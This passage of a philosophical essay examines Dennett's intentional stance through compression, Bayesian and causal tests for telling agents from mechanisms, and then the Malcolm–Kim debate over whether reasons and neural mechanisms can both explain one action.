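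Either man could make more money, depending on how often he bets. If every bet is for one pound at even odds, Jones gains 34 pence a bet on average and Brown gains 90, so Jones keeps up if he places about 2.6 times as many bets. Their descriptions also differ in length. With 33% noise, Jones needs about 0.91 bits per dot to record the exceptions, while Brown needs about 0.29. If Brown's pattern took 500 bits more to state than Jones's, Brown's full description would be shorter only for a series of more than about 800 dots.

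Dennett thought the same could happen with two intentional descriptions of one person. Brown and Jones agree about most of Ella's beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones has made a terrible mistake, but Brown may have made as many mistakes about other things, and each man may treat his own failures as noise. Dennett held that both descriptions could be reliable over the long run, and that there need not be a deeper fact about which one gives her real beliefs, so the choice between them would be up to the observer.

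The all-knowing Martians could have settled the bet by telling Brown and Jones what Ella would do. That would not have decided which description of her was better overall, because the two men had agreed to tolerate some errors in return for simplicity. McCarthy made a related point in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that people destroy these concepts without justification when they insist on a definition that works in every possible state of the world.

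### Are the patterns only in the eye of the observer?

Failing to see a pattern does not remove it. This partly answers the doubt about whether patterns are objective if observers may choose between them. Dennett pointed out that if someone grouped the dots of frame B in fours and wrote each group as a single symbol, hardly anybody would notice the bars, which repeat in tens. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that we miss. These differences affect who can easily find a pattern, but not whether the shorter description exists.

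A more serious worry is that the length of a description depends on the language. If a language had a short word for frame F, that word would describe all 900 of the frame's random dots. Dennett answered that a general system of names would have to cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would be no shorter than the lists of dots. Naming therefore can't compress every frame, but an observer could still prefer a language that suits her favourite cases.

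Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This amount hardly matters when there is a lot of data. But it can easily exceed the few bits needed to state a goal such as winning at chess, and the goal is that short only in a language that already has words for winning and for chess.

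Millhouse (2021), in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns*, proposes a stricter test. The more complex the interpretation needed to find a pattern, the less real the pattern is likely to be. With a large enough codebook, one could read a game of chess into almost any arrangement of Life cells, but the game would come entirely from the codebook. The philosopher James McAllister raises the related problem that data contain many patterns, and scientists need some way to tell which are evidence of something in the world.

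An observer who insists on the best possible predictions, and then on the simplest way to get them, has no choice of model. A note to The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book by Dennett, cites a proof of this by the physicists Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield. They proved that among all the models that predict a process as well as possible, there is a single simplest one, apart from differences that have zero probability of showing up. Jones and Brown have a choice only because they are willing to accept errors.

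### A physicist who has never heard of goals

The Martians are supposed to do without goals because they know physics, but Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley argue that physical reasoning can itself lead to something like goals and beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) cites this argument as part of its motivation.

McGregor and Chrisley imagine a scientist with no concept of wanting or believing. She studies a blob on the floor below a rugged slope. In each trial, a machine releases a ball at the top, and the ball drops from one of two chutes ten centimetres apart. More than nine times out of ten, the blob is under the correct chute within five seconds. The scientist knows that the blob never exceeds a certain speed, but not what is inside it.

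The scientist can still work out which side the blob will be on after three seconds by reasoning backwards from where it will end up. Suppose its top speed is two centimetres a second (the original argument gives no figure). To reach the chute in the remaining two seconds, it must be no more than four centimetres away. A line halfway between the chutes is five centimetres from each, so the blob must already be on that chute's side of the line. The scientist could try to reason forwards from the machine's settings, but the slope is so rugged that the settings that send the ball to the left form a long list with no obvious order.

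So far, the blob seems to have something like a goal, but nothing like a belief. Now suppose that after the ball starts to roll, a lead-lined box closes around the slope, and a magnet inside diverts the ball to the other chute. If none of the magnet's effects can reach the blob, it must move as it would have without the magnet, so the scientist predicts that it will go to the wrong chute. To make this prediction, she has to consider where the ball would have gone without the magnet. People reason similarly when they predict that a girl will look for her marble where she left it, although someone moved it while she was out of the room.

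This argument shows that physical knowledge can give someone a reason to use goals and beliefs, or at least something very like them. It does not show that Nozick's Martians would have that reason, because McGregor and Chrisley assume that reasoning backwards is the most practical way to predict, and the Martians can always calculate forwards. McGregor and Chrisley also find a weakness in the story of Mrs Gardner. A Martian who only ever calculates forwards would be just as amazed by someone who glances at a slope and predicts that a falling rock will cross a line halfway down. Nobody supposes that the rock wants to reach the bottom, so the Martian's amazement in the story does not prove that he is missing a fact about beliefs.

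### Comparing goals and mechanisms by Bayes' rule

Dennett never said exactly how to weigh brevity against error. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a system as a device if they state directly which outputs follow from which inputs. They describe it as an agent if they state a goal and assume that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Before seeing any behaviour, they give each kind of description a probability of one half. They then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

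P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability that the goal-based descriptions together assigned to what the system actually did, and *D* is the same for the device descriptions. In the most general version, a device description *L* bits long starts with a weight of 2^−*L*. Each extra bit halves that weight, and a long description can make up for this only by predicting better.

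They tried a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions make its next move depend on its last move and on what is in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The goal-based descriptions say that it is heading for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. The scores below measure how badly each kind of description predicted the moves, so lower is better:

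| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so a small difference between them means a large ratio of probabilities. When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes an agent about 940 times more probable than a device. Random movement fits both descriptions badly, and the calculation slightly favours a device.

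The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. The device descriptions scored 64.5, and the goal-based ones scored 92.1 if the goal had to stay the same but only 30.3 if it could change. Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following triangle might seem to want to avoid walls, until one sees how simple a rule would produce the same moves. This resembles what Bennett's unity condition implies for the thermostat. But avoiding walls was not among the goals they tested, so the scores do not show that this goal describes the triangle worse than the rule does.

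### An invented example in bits

As an invented example of such a comparison, suppose a machine does one of two things at every step, so that listing its behaviour takes one bit a step. A perfect mechanical model takes 1,000 bits to state and never makes an error. A goal model takes only 20 bits to state but needs another 0.2 bits a step to correct its predictions, which means it typically assigns a probability of about 87% to what the machine does next. After *n* steps, the total for the mechanical model is still 1,000 bits, while the total for the goal model is 20 + 0.2*n* bits.

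| Steps | Listing the behaviour | Mechanical model | Goal model | Mechanical model already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 220 | 0 |
| 4,900 | 4,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,020 | 0 |

The goal model needs fewer bits in total until step 4,900, when its losses have added up to the 980 bits it saved at the start. By Bayes' rule, each bit of difference doubles the odds. At step 4,850 the goal model is ahead by 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one, and at step 4,950 it is behind by the same amount.

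The last column is for someone who already has the mechanical model, perhaps because she built the machine. If she does not count that model's length, the goal model's total is 20 bits higher before the machine has done anything. Even if she also ignores the goal model's length, its total is higher from the first step onward.

The defender of the fallback argument has this last column in mind. She assumes that science has already found the mechanism, and asks why anyone would then use a description that makes errors. In that case, it makes sense to ignore the length of the mechanical model. Length counts against a model because a long, detailed account is less likely to be true than a short one before we have checked it, and that reason no longer applies once someone has opened the machine and confirmed every detail. If she cares only about predicting this one machine, and calculation takes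 her no time or effort, the goal model gives her no advantage.

But a description can be longer than the mechanical one and still pick out a real pattern, because Dennett's test requires only that it be shorter than a list of the data. After 10,000 steps, the goal model takes 2,020 bits and the list takes 10,000, so the goal model passes, even though the mechanical model has been shorter since step 4,900. It still passes once the mechanism is discovered, because the discovery doesn't change the length of the goal model or the list.

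### Which costs to count

The example left out the work of calculating. Suppose the mechanical model takes an hour to predict each step and the goal model takes a second. Anyone who needs an answer within a minute must use the goal model, however many bits it loses. More generally, the goal model is better at every length for someone who would give up more than 0.2 bits of accuracy a step to avoid the calculation. Dennett similarly held that predictions from the physical stance override those from the design stance, which override intentional ones, but that the more reliable predictions usually take too much work to calculate.

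Ignoring the computation needed to make predictions can also unfairly favour goal-based descriptions. "It wants to win at Go" is a very short description of AlphaGo's policy network, the part of the Go-playing program that proposes moves. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with a mechanical description, which would be mostly a huge list of numbers. But people can use the short description to predict moves only if they can work out how to win at Go. The instruction "find the best move for this goal" could itself be written as a computer program and counted as part of a mechanical description, so leaving out the planning gives goal-based descriptions an advantage of at most that program's length.

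Orseau and colleagues suggest that one could instead count the time it takes to run a description. If time is counted for the devices but planning time is not counted for the agents, almost everything may look like an agent, so they propose counting the length of each goal twice to compensate. They also allow that the starting probabilities could depend on the observer's knowledge and computing power. No experiment on the system could determine how many bits an hour of calculation should count as, because that depends on what the observer needs.

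Suppose ten machines pursue the same goal by completely different mechanisms, and someone observes each for 1,000 steps. The ten mechanical models take 10,000 bits to state, whereas one goal model covers all the machines in 20 + 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,020 bits. A scientist who has the ten mechanical models still has none for an eleventh machine, but she can apply the goal model to it at once if she has reason to think it has the same goal. The same applies to the share order, because different people could have placed it in many different ways.

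When the same machine faces a new situation, a mechanical model of its parts will still be correct, but a summary of its past responses may not be. The goal model makes a stronger prediction, for example that the machine will find another route when someone blocks the usual one. That prediction may be wrong, because a machine can reach a goal in familiar surroundings by a method that fails elsewhere.

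None of these difficulties affects Nozick's Martians, who can read off the state of an eleventh machine as easily as that of the first and can calculate what it will do in any surroundings. They are the only predictors for whom the last column of the table covers everything that matters. Even a scientist with a perfect model of one brain would need time and computing power to run it, and would have to start again with the next brain.

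### A goal for every system

McGregor and colleagues later generalised the lectern example. They model a system as a process that receives inputs and produces outputs. An observer interprets the system as an agent by describing the environment it supposedly believes it is in and what would count as success there. The interpretation is permissible if the system behaves in whatever way makes success most likely. They found that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and that every deterministic system has one on which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper, gives the proofs.

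Any system can be described as an agent pursuing a goal if we imagine surroundings in which any departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible. A lectern, for example, can be described as staying still because it believes that moving would make it fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to anyone who hopes to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues.

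Comparing the lengths of descriptions answers part of this challenge. Stating the goal of doing exactly what the machine does requires spelling out what it does, which takes about as many bits as the mechanical model. In the invented example, such a goal would take about 1,000 bits to state instead of 20, so it would have no advantage over the mechanical model. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which permissible interpretations are better or more natural, and they suspect that the answer has to do with limits on what a system can remember and compute.

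Their framework also shows that the beliefs that explain a system's behavior may differ from an outsider's best estimate of the facts. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. Its first attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding, which puts it in situation X. If it fails, it enters situation Y. The agent cannot tell which has happened. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. An outsider would bet on X. But the agent has nothing left to gain in X, so it should choose B, as if it were certain that it was in Y. Even someone who knows all the physical probabilities therefore needs to know the agent's goal to say which beliefs would explain its choice.

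### Finding agents by experiment

Causal knowledge competes with a goal model in the invented example, but *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses it to find out which systems have goals. The paper defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that the method of Orseau and colleagues considers only what a system actually does, so it might mistake the rock for an agent. That method also has little data to use when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because a single bit can't be compressed.

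Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, 0.30. The experimenters then put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. Choosing left now gives it a 0.70 chance, so an agent that wants cheese will switch to left.

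Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenters make its choice irrelevant to where it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the position of the cheese. If they make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the ice. The mouse therefore cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments will correctly identify a system's decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions, for example that every agent always makes the best possible choice, which real mice do not.

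Experimenters can test whether a mouse has a goal without knowing anything about its brain, by changing its surroundings and observing whether it adapts. Nozick's Martians would not even need the experiments. They could calculate from physics alone what the mouse or the stockbroker would do if actions had different effects, and so discover that the mouse adapts to where the cheese is and the broker to what will get him the shares. On this approach, complete causal knowledge would make it easier to tell which systems have goals.

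By this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent by itself, because if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same of most programs that have learned by trial and error and then stopped learning. Orseau and colleagues judge a system by how briefly we can describe what it does, and on that basis there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward AlphaGo's policy network. Kenton and colleagues judge a system by whether it would adapt, so the network would probably not count as an agent on its own.

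In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether the physical workings of a system are consistent with treating its internal states as beliefs about things it cannot observe, and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs. This is a different question from whether the intentional stance predicts better than the physical one, and answering it requires a model of the mechanism.

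In theory, adapting well is also linked to knowing about causes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an agent that makes the best choice under each of a wide range of changes to its surroundings. In almost all cases that meet the paper's assumptions, someone who knew all those choices could work out the causal structure of everything that affects the agent's success. A system that pursued its goal that well under all those changes would therefore have to be sensitive to that structure, which a fixed response like the thermostat's is not.

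## Whether a reason and a mechanism can both explain the same act

A pattern in what someone believes and wants could be real without causing anything he does. His behaviour would then have other causes, and the fallback argument's third premise, that a weaker account of behaviour should yield to a stronger one, would look more convincing. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to fetch it. His neighbours say he climbed because he wanted his hat back. A physiologist might one day explain the same climb by tracing every contraction of his muscles to earlier states of his nervous system. If her explanation is complete, it is hard to see what his wanting the hat could add to it.

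### Malcolm's argument

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm used the hat on the roof to argue that the two explanations exclude each other. Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a finished theory of the nervous system that explains and predicts every movement of a human body, except when something outside pushes or pulls it. The two explanations of the climb would then have these forms:

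- *Neural:* Whenever an organism with a certain structure is in neural state *q*, it makes movement *m*. This man has that structure and was in state *q*, so he made movement *m*.
- *Purposive:* If a man wants his hat back and believes he has to climb a ladder to get it, he will climb unless something stands in the way. This man had that desire and that belief, and nothing stood in the way, so he climbed.

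The neural law could have been different, and only research can establish it. Malcolm thought the purposive principle was true because of what its words mean. Suppose the man had a ladder, wasn't afraid of heights, didn't expect anyone to take the ladder away, and had no other reason to stay on the ground. If he still didn't climb, we would conclude that he wasn't trying to get his hat back.

Malcolm inferred that neural laws could not be more basic than purposive principles, because a principle that is true by its meaning cannot fail and so cannot depend on a law of nature. By contrast, the rule that people get hungry when they go without food depends on a more basic law about starved cells, and would fail if the cells did not starve. Brain science could not refute a purposive principle either. It could show at most that the principle applies to nobody, because nobody wants or intends anything.

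Malcolm argued that a complete neural theory would show exactly that:

1. The man's neural states were sufficient for all his movements on the ladder.
2. He would therefore have moved in the same way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. A cause makes a difference, which means that without it the effect would not have occurred.
4. The man's desire was therefore not a cause of his movements, and does not explain them.
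5. The same holds for everyone. But desires and intentions are so closely tied to behaviour that nobody could have them if they never affected what anyone did.

Malcolm found this conclusion hard even to state. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so anyone who asserted that the theory was true of everyone would be a counterexample to it. He did not think this proved the theory false, because the world might have contained only creatures without intentions. In a postscript, he admitted that he had not really proved that the same movements cannot have two complete explanations, and hoped someone would convincingly defend the opposite view.

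### The motor in the door

Alvin Goldman, another American philosopher, replied to Malcolm in 1969. He accepted that a desire can cause an action only if the action would not have happened without it, leaving aside cases where another cause would have produced the action anyway. But he argued that a neural state can be sufficient for the climb even though the man would not have climbed without his desire.

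Malcolm describes a man who turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. The man did not open the door, because the motor would have opened it anyway. Malcolm thought that a complete neural theory would similarly undermine the claim that the man moved his own hand. But the man's claim to have opened the door fails only because the motor runs independently of the knob. If turning the knob had switched the motor on, the motor would still have been sufficient to open the door, yet the door would have stayed shut if he had not turned the knob.

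Malcolm also imagined a technician who controls a boy's limbs through his nervous system while the boy appears to be chasing a ball. The boy's legs would move regardless of what he wanted, so he would not be running to get the ball. But a physiologist who merely traces the causes of an ordinary boy's movements does not make them independent of his wishes.

Goldman described a case in which a law links each desire to a neural state, so that neither occurs without the other. In that case, if the man had not wanted his hat, he would not have been in the neural state that moved him, and he would have stayed on the ground.

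However, a law of this kind is not enough to make the desire a cause, just as a falling barometer is linked to a storm without causing it. Malcolm had made a similar objection to epiphenomenalism, the view that brain states cause both our intentions and our movements while the intentions cause nothing. He argued that if this were true, the brain state that makes people climb ladders might always have given them the intention not to climb them. Goldman showed that this inference was invalid, but a full answer must also explain how the desire and the neural state are related.

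The reason and the mechanism might be the same thing. Malcolm rejected this because he thought we could verify it only by finding out where in the brain an intention is located, which he considered meaningless. But David Armstrong and David Lewis had proposed another way to establish the identity. They held that we identify mental states by their causal roles (Raatikainen, 2018, *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*). If a neural state plays the role of wanting one's hat back, then it is that desire, and we don't need to locate the desire separately.

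### Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion

The Korean-American philosopher Jaegwon Kim reopened the debate between Malcolm and Goldman in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989). His principle of explanatory exclusion is that one event cannot have two explanations that are each complete and independent of the other. Liu (2001), in *A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem*, lists five ways in which Kim thought two supposed causes of one event could be related. Applied to the man on the ladder, they are:

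| Relation | What it would mean for the man's desire | Do the causes compete? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | His desire is the neural state. | No, there is only one cause. |
| Dependence | His desire is distinct from the neural state but depends on it. | No, they are not independent. |
| Parts of one cause | The climb required both, and neither was sufficient. | No, neither is complete. |
| Links in a chain | His desire produced the neural state, or the reverse. | No, one depends on the other. |
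| Separate sufficient causes | Either would have moved him up the ladder without the other. | Yes |

If a neural theory is complete, the man's desire can't have supplied a missing part of the neural cause or been a separate link that filled a gap in the causal chain. It is also hard to believe that every human action has two sufficient causes that happen to coincide, like two bullets from a firing squad that hit at the same moment. The remaining views are that the desire is identical to the neural state or depends on it, and on either view the neighbours' explanation can be true. In 1989 Kim thought we should regard the desire's power to move the man as dependent on the neural state's power to do so.

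Kim's principle is therefore weaker than the third premise of the fallback argument, because it gives us a reason to drop one of two explanations only if both are complete and neither depends on the other. The neighbours can keep their explanation if they can say how the man's desire is related to his brain.

Kim later took a harder line. According to *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016), he originally did not exclude mental causes that depended on the physical cause, but later did so on the ground that the physical cause is sufficient by itself. Raatikainen sets out the later argument as five statements that cannot all be true:

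- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
- Every physical event has a physical cause.
- Mental events sometimes cause physical events, and do so because of their mental properties.
- These physical events do not all have two separate sufficient causes.
- No event has more than one cause unless it has separate sufficient causes.

Kim considered the last four unobjectionable, so he gave up the first and concluded that mental properties are physical properties. On this view, the man's desire did make him climb, because it was a state of his brain. Many philosophers resist this conclusion because of an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1967. If creatures with very different brains can all want the same thing, then wanting it cannot be the same property as being in one particular neural state.

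Donald Davidson and Tyler Burge thought Kim had confused causes with explanations. Davidson held that causation relates particular events, however we describe them. On his view, the event that made the man climb was both a desire and a change in his brain, and calling it one or the other does not alter its effects. Burge argued that a complete set of physical causes does not rule out other kinds of causal explanation, since psychology and physiology describe different patterns in the same events.

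Liu thinks Kim can answer both of them with the modest assumption that a causal explanation is true only if the cause it names caused the event. This is hard to deny, because if the man wanted his hat but climbed because someone had dared him to, his neighbours' explanation would be false, however well it fitted his behaviour. Davidson can reply that the desire and the neural state were one event, but he then has to say whether that event made the man climb because it was a desire for the hat or only because of its physical properties.

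### Explaining the person and explaining the parts

The neighbours and the physiologist may be explaining different things. The neighbours explain an action, climbing a ladder, while the physiologist explains muscle contractions and limb movements. Malcolm knew this reply from the philosopher A. I. Melden, who had argued that biological causes were irrelevant to understanding human actions.

In his first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969), Dennett distinguished the personal level of explanation, which concerns people and their sensations and activities, from the "sub-personal" level of brains and events in the nervous system. If a woman pulls her hand away because it hurts, we can say that she was in pain, that she knew where, and that this made her react. Dennett thought there was nothing more to say at the personal level. On his view, to explain further we have to talk about nerves,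 and then we are no longer talking about her pain.

Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this distinction, which she thinks Dennett gave up in the 1970s. Scientists can explain the laws governing a gas's pressure and temperature by the motion of its molecules, but she sees no prospect of a similar explanation for what people do for reasons. We understand why the man climbed when we see that climbing was sensible, given what he wanted. The firing of a nerve cell is neither sensible nor foolish, so an account of his nerve cells cannot give us that understanding.

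Hornsby also doubts that there is any general puzzle about how thoughts can make a difference. If someone boards a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster, we may know that she would have boarded another if she had thought differently. In Hornsby's view, such facts become puzzling only because of assumptions philosophers make. Descartes, for example, separated the soul from the body and then had to explain how it could move a gland in the brain. She thinks that philosophers who identify thoughts with physical states have created a similar problem for themselves.

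*Mechanism and purpose* makes a related argument about goals in nature. A mechanistic explanation shows how a mechanism produces its effect, and a purposive one shows how a means serves its goal. If both explanations are complete and neither could replace the other without loss, Kim's principle is false.

But the two explanations of the climb have to fit together more closely than this reply suggests. The man could not have climbed the ladder unless his arms and legs had moved. If he would not have climbed without wanting his hat, then his arms and legs would not have moved in that way either. The neighbours' explanation therefore implies something about the movements that the physiologist explains. Malcolm raised the same difficulty when he insisted that the accounts would conflict if both were meant to explain one man's climb on one occasion. Campbell and Moore (2009), in *On Kim's exclusion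 principle*, likewise conclude that none of the standard versions of the reply entirely succeeds. However, they think Kim can keep his principle only by giving up his long-standing criticism of nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them.

### Dennett's argument of 1973

Dennett's "Mechanism and Responsibility" (1973) rejects the principle that a mechanistic explanation of human movements makes any explanation by beliefs and desires false, as Strander recounts in *Tropism and Equivocation*. Dennett wanted to protect moral responsibility, which he thought presupposes intentional description. He wrote about "motions" rather than actions because calling the man's climb an action would already assume that the man had a purpose.

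Dennett's main opponent was the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who called behaviour rational only if a logically relevant consideration can influence it. For example, a man who has climbed up to get his hat will come down if somebody tells him it has just blown into the hedge. MacIntyre argued that if this information is necessary and sufficient to change the man's mind, then nothing else, including the state of his glands, can be sufficient on that occasion.

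Dennett took MacIntyre to be worried that sufficient causes would make a person as inflexible as the digger wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow. He agreed that any physical mechanism is finite and so must fail to respond to some relevant considerations. A man might not notice that his ladder is rotten, for example. But this shows only that people are imperfectly rational, which everyone knew. The wasp's routine looks mindless because its explanation is so short. If a physiologist gave us "twenty volumes of fine print" describing the control system behind a man's behaviour, we could not conclude that he was mindless too. Dennett thought that a simple mechanism does rule out an intentional description, a view much like Bennett's later one, but that philosophers had wrongly generalised from simple examples to complex ones.

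Strander objects that Dennett answered a stronger claim than MacIntyre made. MacIntyre required only that some relevant considerations, not every one, be able to influence a rational person. A finite mechanism can easily meet this weaker requirement. MacIntyre's argument still fails, for much the same reason as Malcolm's. The news about the hat reaches the man as sound, which affects his ears and then his brain, so his neural states are sufficient for his coming down partly because they carry the news. MacIntyre spoke of sufficient conditions that operate independently of a person's deliberation, but the brain processes that bring the man down the ladder are not independent of his deliberation.

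Dennett's defence has another weakness. He said that intentional explanations are not simply causal ones, because they show why an action was reasonable. Puttergill (1997), in *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, illustrates the difference. Believing that a car is about to hit a pedestrian gives you a reason to shout a warning. The belief may also cause you to freeze, but without giving you a reason to do so. Puttergill argues that Dennett reconciled mechanism only with a thin kind of intentional explanation, which falls short of what we need to hold people responsible. To show that someone acted on a desire, we have to show that the desire made a difference to what they did, as well as that it makes the act look reasonable.

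### Causes as things one could change

Philosophers who followed James Woodward's 2003 work define making a difference more exactly. On their account, called interventionism, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, or at least its probability, while everything else that matters stays the same. The change in the first must come entirely from the intervention, which must not affect the second by any other route. For example, researchers test whether penicillin cures an infection by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others. If the nurses also gave the first group better food, the trial would not show that the drug had worked.

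Eronen's *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* applies the interventionist account of causation to Dennett's theory. Critics had objected that the theory makes beliefs useful for predicting actions but not causes of them. Dennett at one point accepted that conclusion, but in a footnote to "Real Patterns" he wrote that anyone who has found such a predictive pattern has also found a causal power, which experimenters can test by changing one thing and observing another. Eronen supports this remark with a theory of causation on which a belief causes an action if changing the belief would change the action. If Jim wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen, he will go there. If someone convinces him that it has run out, he will probably go to the cafeteria instead.

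Psychologists intervene on beliefs in misinformation experiments. They show people an event and later give some of them misleading information about it. People might see a pickpocket in a black hat, hear later that the hat was red, and then report having seen a red hat. If the experimenters assign people to groups at random and control for other influences, they can attribute the difference in reports to the changed belief without knowing which neurons store it.

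But if the man's beliefs depend on his neural states, telling him that his hat is in the hedge can't change his belief without also changing his brain. The original definition requires experimenters to hold everything else fixed, so by that standard no belief could be a cause. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner made this objection in 2009. Woodward and others have since changed the definition to let a thing's physical basis vary along with it. Eronen points out that scientists already allow this. They can study how a newspaper's editorial policy affects voters without holding fixed all the physical details on which the policy depends.

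Baumgartner then objected that the new definition lets mental states count as causes too easily. Changing a belief necessarily changes the brain, so beliefs would seem to count as causes of whatever their physical basis causes. No experiment could distinguish a belief that had an effect from one that merely accompanied a neural cause. Eronen's answer depends on the fact that one belief can have many physical bases, which an older example about a pigeon helps to explain.

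### A pigeon that pecks at red

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's scarlet color was sufficient for the peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its redness was irrelevant. Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson patch, and would have ignored a blue one. Yablo called a cause proportional if it includes everything that made a difference to the effect and as little else as possible. The redness of the patch is proportional to the peck, and its exact shade is too specific.

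Menzies summarises Yablo's answer to Kim in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*. Yablo argues that red and scarlet do not compete as causes, and that a mental property is related to its underlying neural property as red is to scarlet, or in a very similar way.

The same test applies to the man and his hat. Suppose that his brain can be in any of six states, and that he wants the hat back in all of them. In four he believes the hat is on the roof, and in two he believes it is in the hedge. He is in fact in state N1.

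| Neural state | Where he thinks his hat is | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| N1 (actual) | On the roof | Climbs, left foot first |
| N2 | On the roof | Climbs, right foot first |
| N3 | On the roof | Climbs, left foot first |
| N4 | On the roof | Climbs, right foot first |
| N5 | In the hedge | Searches the hedge |
| N6 | In the hedge | Searches the hedge |

The man would still climb the ladder in three of the other five brain states, so if all five are equally likely, moving him out of N1 prevents the climb only 40% of the time. Changing his belief about the hat prevents it every time, because it puts him in N5 or N6.

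N1 was sufficient for the climb, as Malcolm's first step requires, but his second step is false in this example. Without the belief that his hat was on the roof, the man would have been in N5 or N6 and would have searched the hedge instead of climbing. The belief passes Malcolm's own test for a cause more easily than the neural state does, because without N1 the man might have been in N2 and climbed anyway.

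Which cause is more proportional depends on what we want to explain. The man's belief can't explain why he started with his left foot, because it is the same in N1 and N2. Only the physiologist, not the neighbours, can answer that question. The neural state is the more proportional cause of his exact movements, while the belief is the more proportional cause of his climbing at all.

The physiologist can also do more than the table first suggests. If she knows all six states, she can put the man in N5 and prevent the climb as reliably as anyone who changes his mind by talking to him. She could also group N1 to N4 under one name and use the group in her explanations, but she would then have to say what the four states have in common. If they share some simple physical feature, the man's belief may be that feature, as Kim's identity option allows. If all they share is that they lead him to look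 for his hat on the roof, by a ladder, a drainpipe or the stairs, she is giving the neighbours' explanation in different words.

Yablo's comparison with colours has critics. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that mental and neural properties do not meet the conditions that red and scarlet do. For example, no patch can be scarlet and crimson all over at once, but the paper denies that the neural states beneath one mental state must exclude each other like this. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, objects that a mental state can be a cause without being proportional. Suppose the man would have climbed just as readily for his scarf. Wanting his hat would then be too specific to be the proportional cause, yet it is still why he climbed. This objection applies to the idea that mental and physical causes compete and the more proportional one wins, but not to the interventionist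 claim that both can be causes, which needs no exact parallel with colours.

Eronen's answer to Baumgartner relies on cases like the one in the table. If each belief had only one possible neural state, it would be arbitrary to call the belief a further cause. When many combinations of neural events can produce the same belief, a single event may affect the act only if many others have the right values, while the link between belief and act holds more generally. Eronen concedes that once we know the whole causal structure, no further experiment could show that the belief is a cause, but we can find out only through research whether a brain has such a structure.

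### Whether the neural state still does the work

In a 2007 article that Raatikainen quotes, Kim allowed that actions may depend on mental states in the way interventionists describe, but denied that this is enough for agency. He wrote that "agency requires the productive/generative conception of causation", on which a cause brings about its effect through a continuous process, such as a flow of energy. On this view, the man's neural state moved his legs by sending signals down his nerves. We may be able to tell from his belief when he would have climbed, but the belief didn't produce the movement.

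Kim was right that one event can depend on another that did not produce it, as in Lombrozo's case of the bystander who accidentally trips a bodyguard. But most people would still count the accident among the causes of the victim's death. If agency required production, someone who deliberately tripped the bodyguard would have played no part in the killing.

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out a similar difficulty with muscles. A nerve signal releases calcium, which moves a protein out of the way so that the muscle can contract using energy it has already stored, rather than energy from the signal. If causes had to pass energy to their effects, the state of the man's brain would not have caused his legs to move either, and the physiologist's explanation would fail along with the neighbours'.

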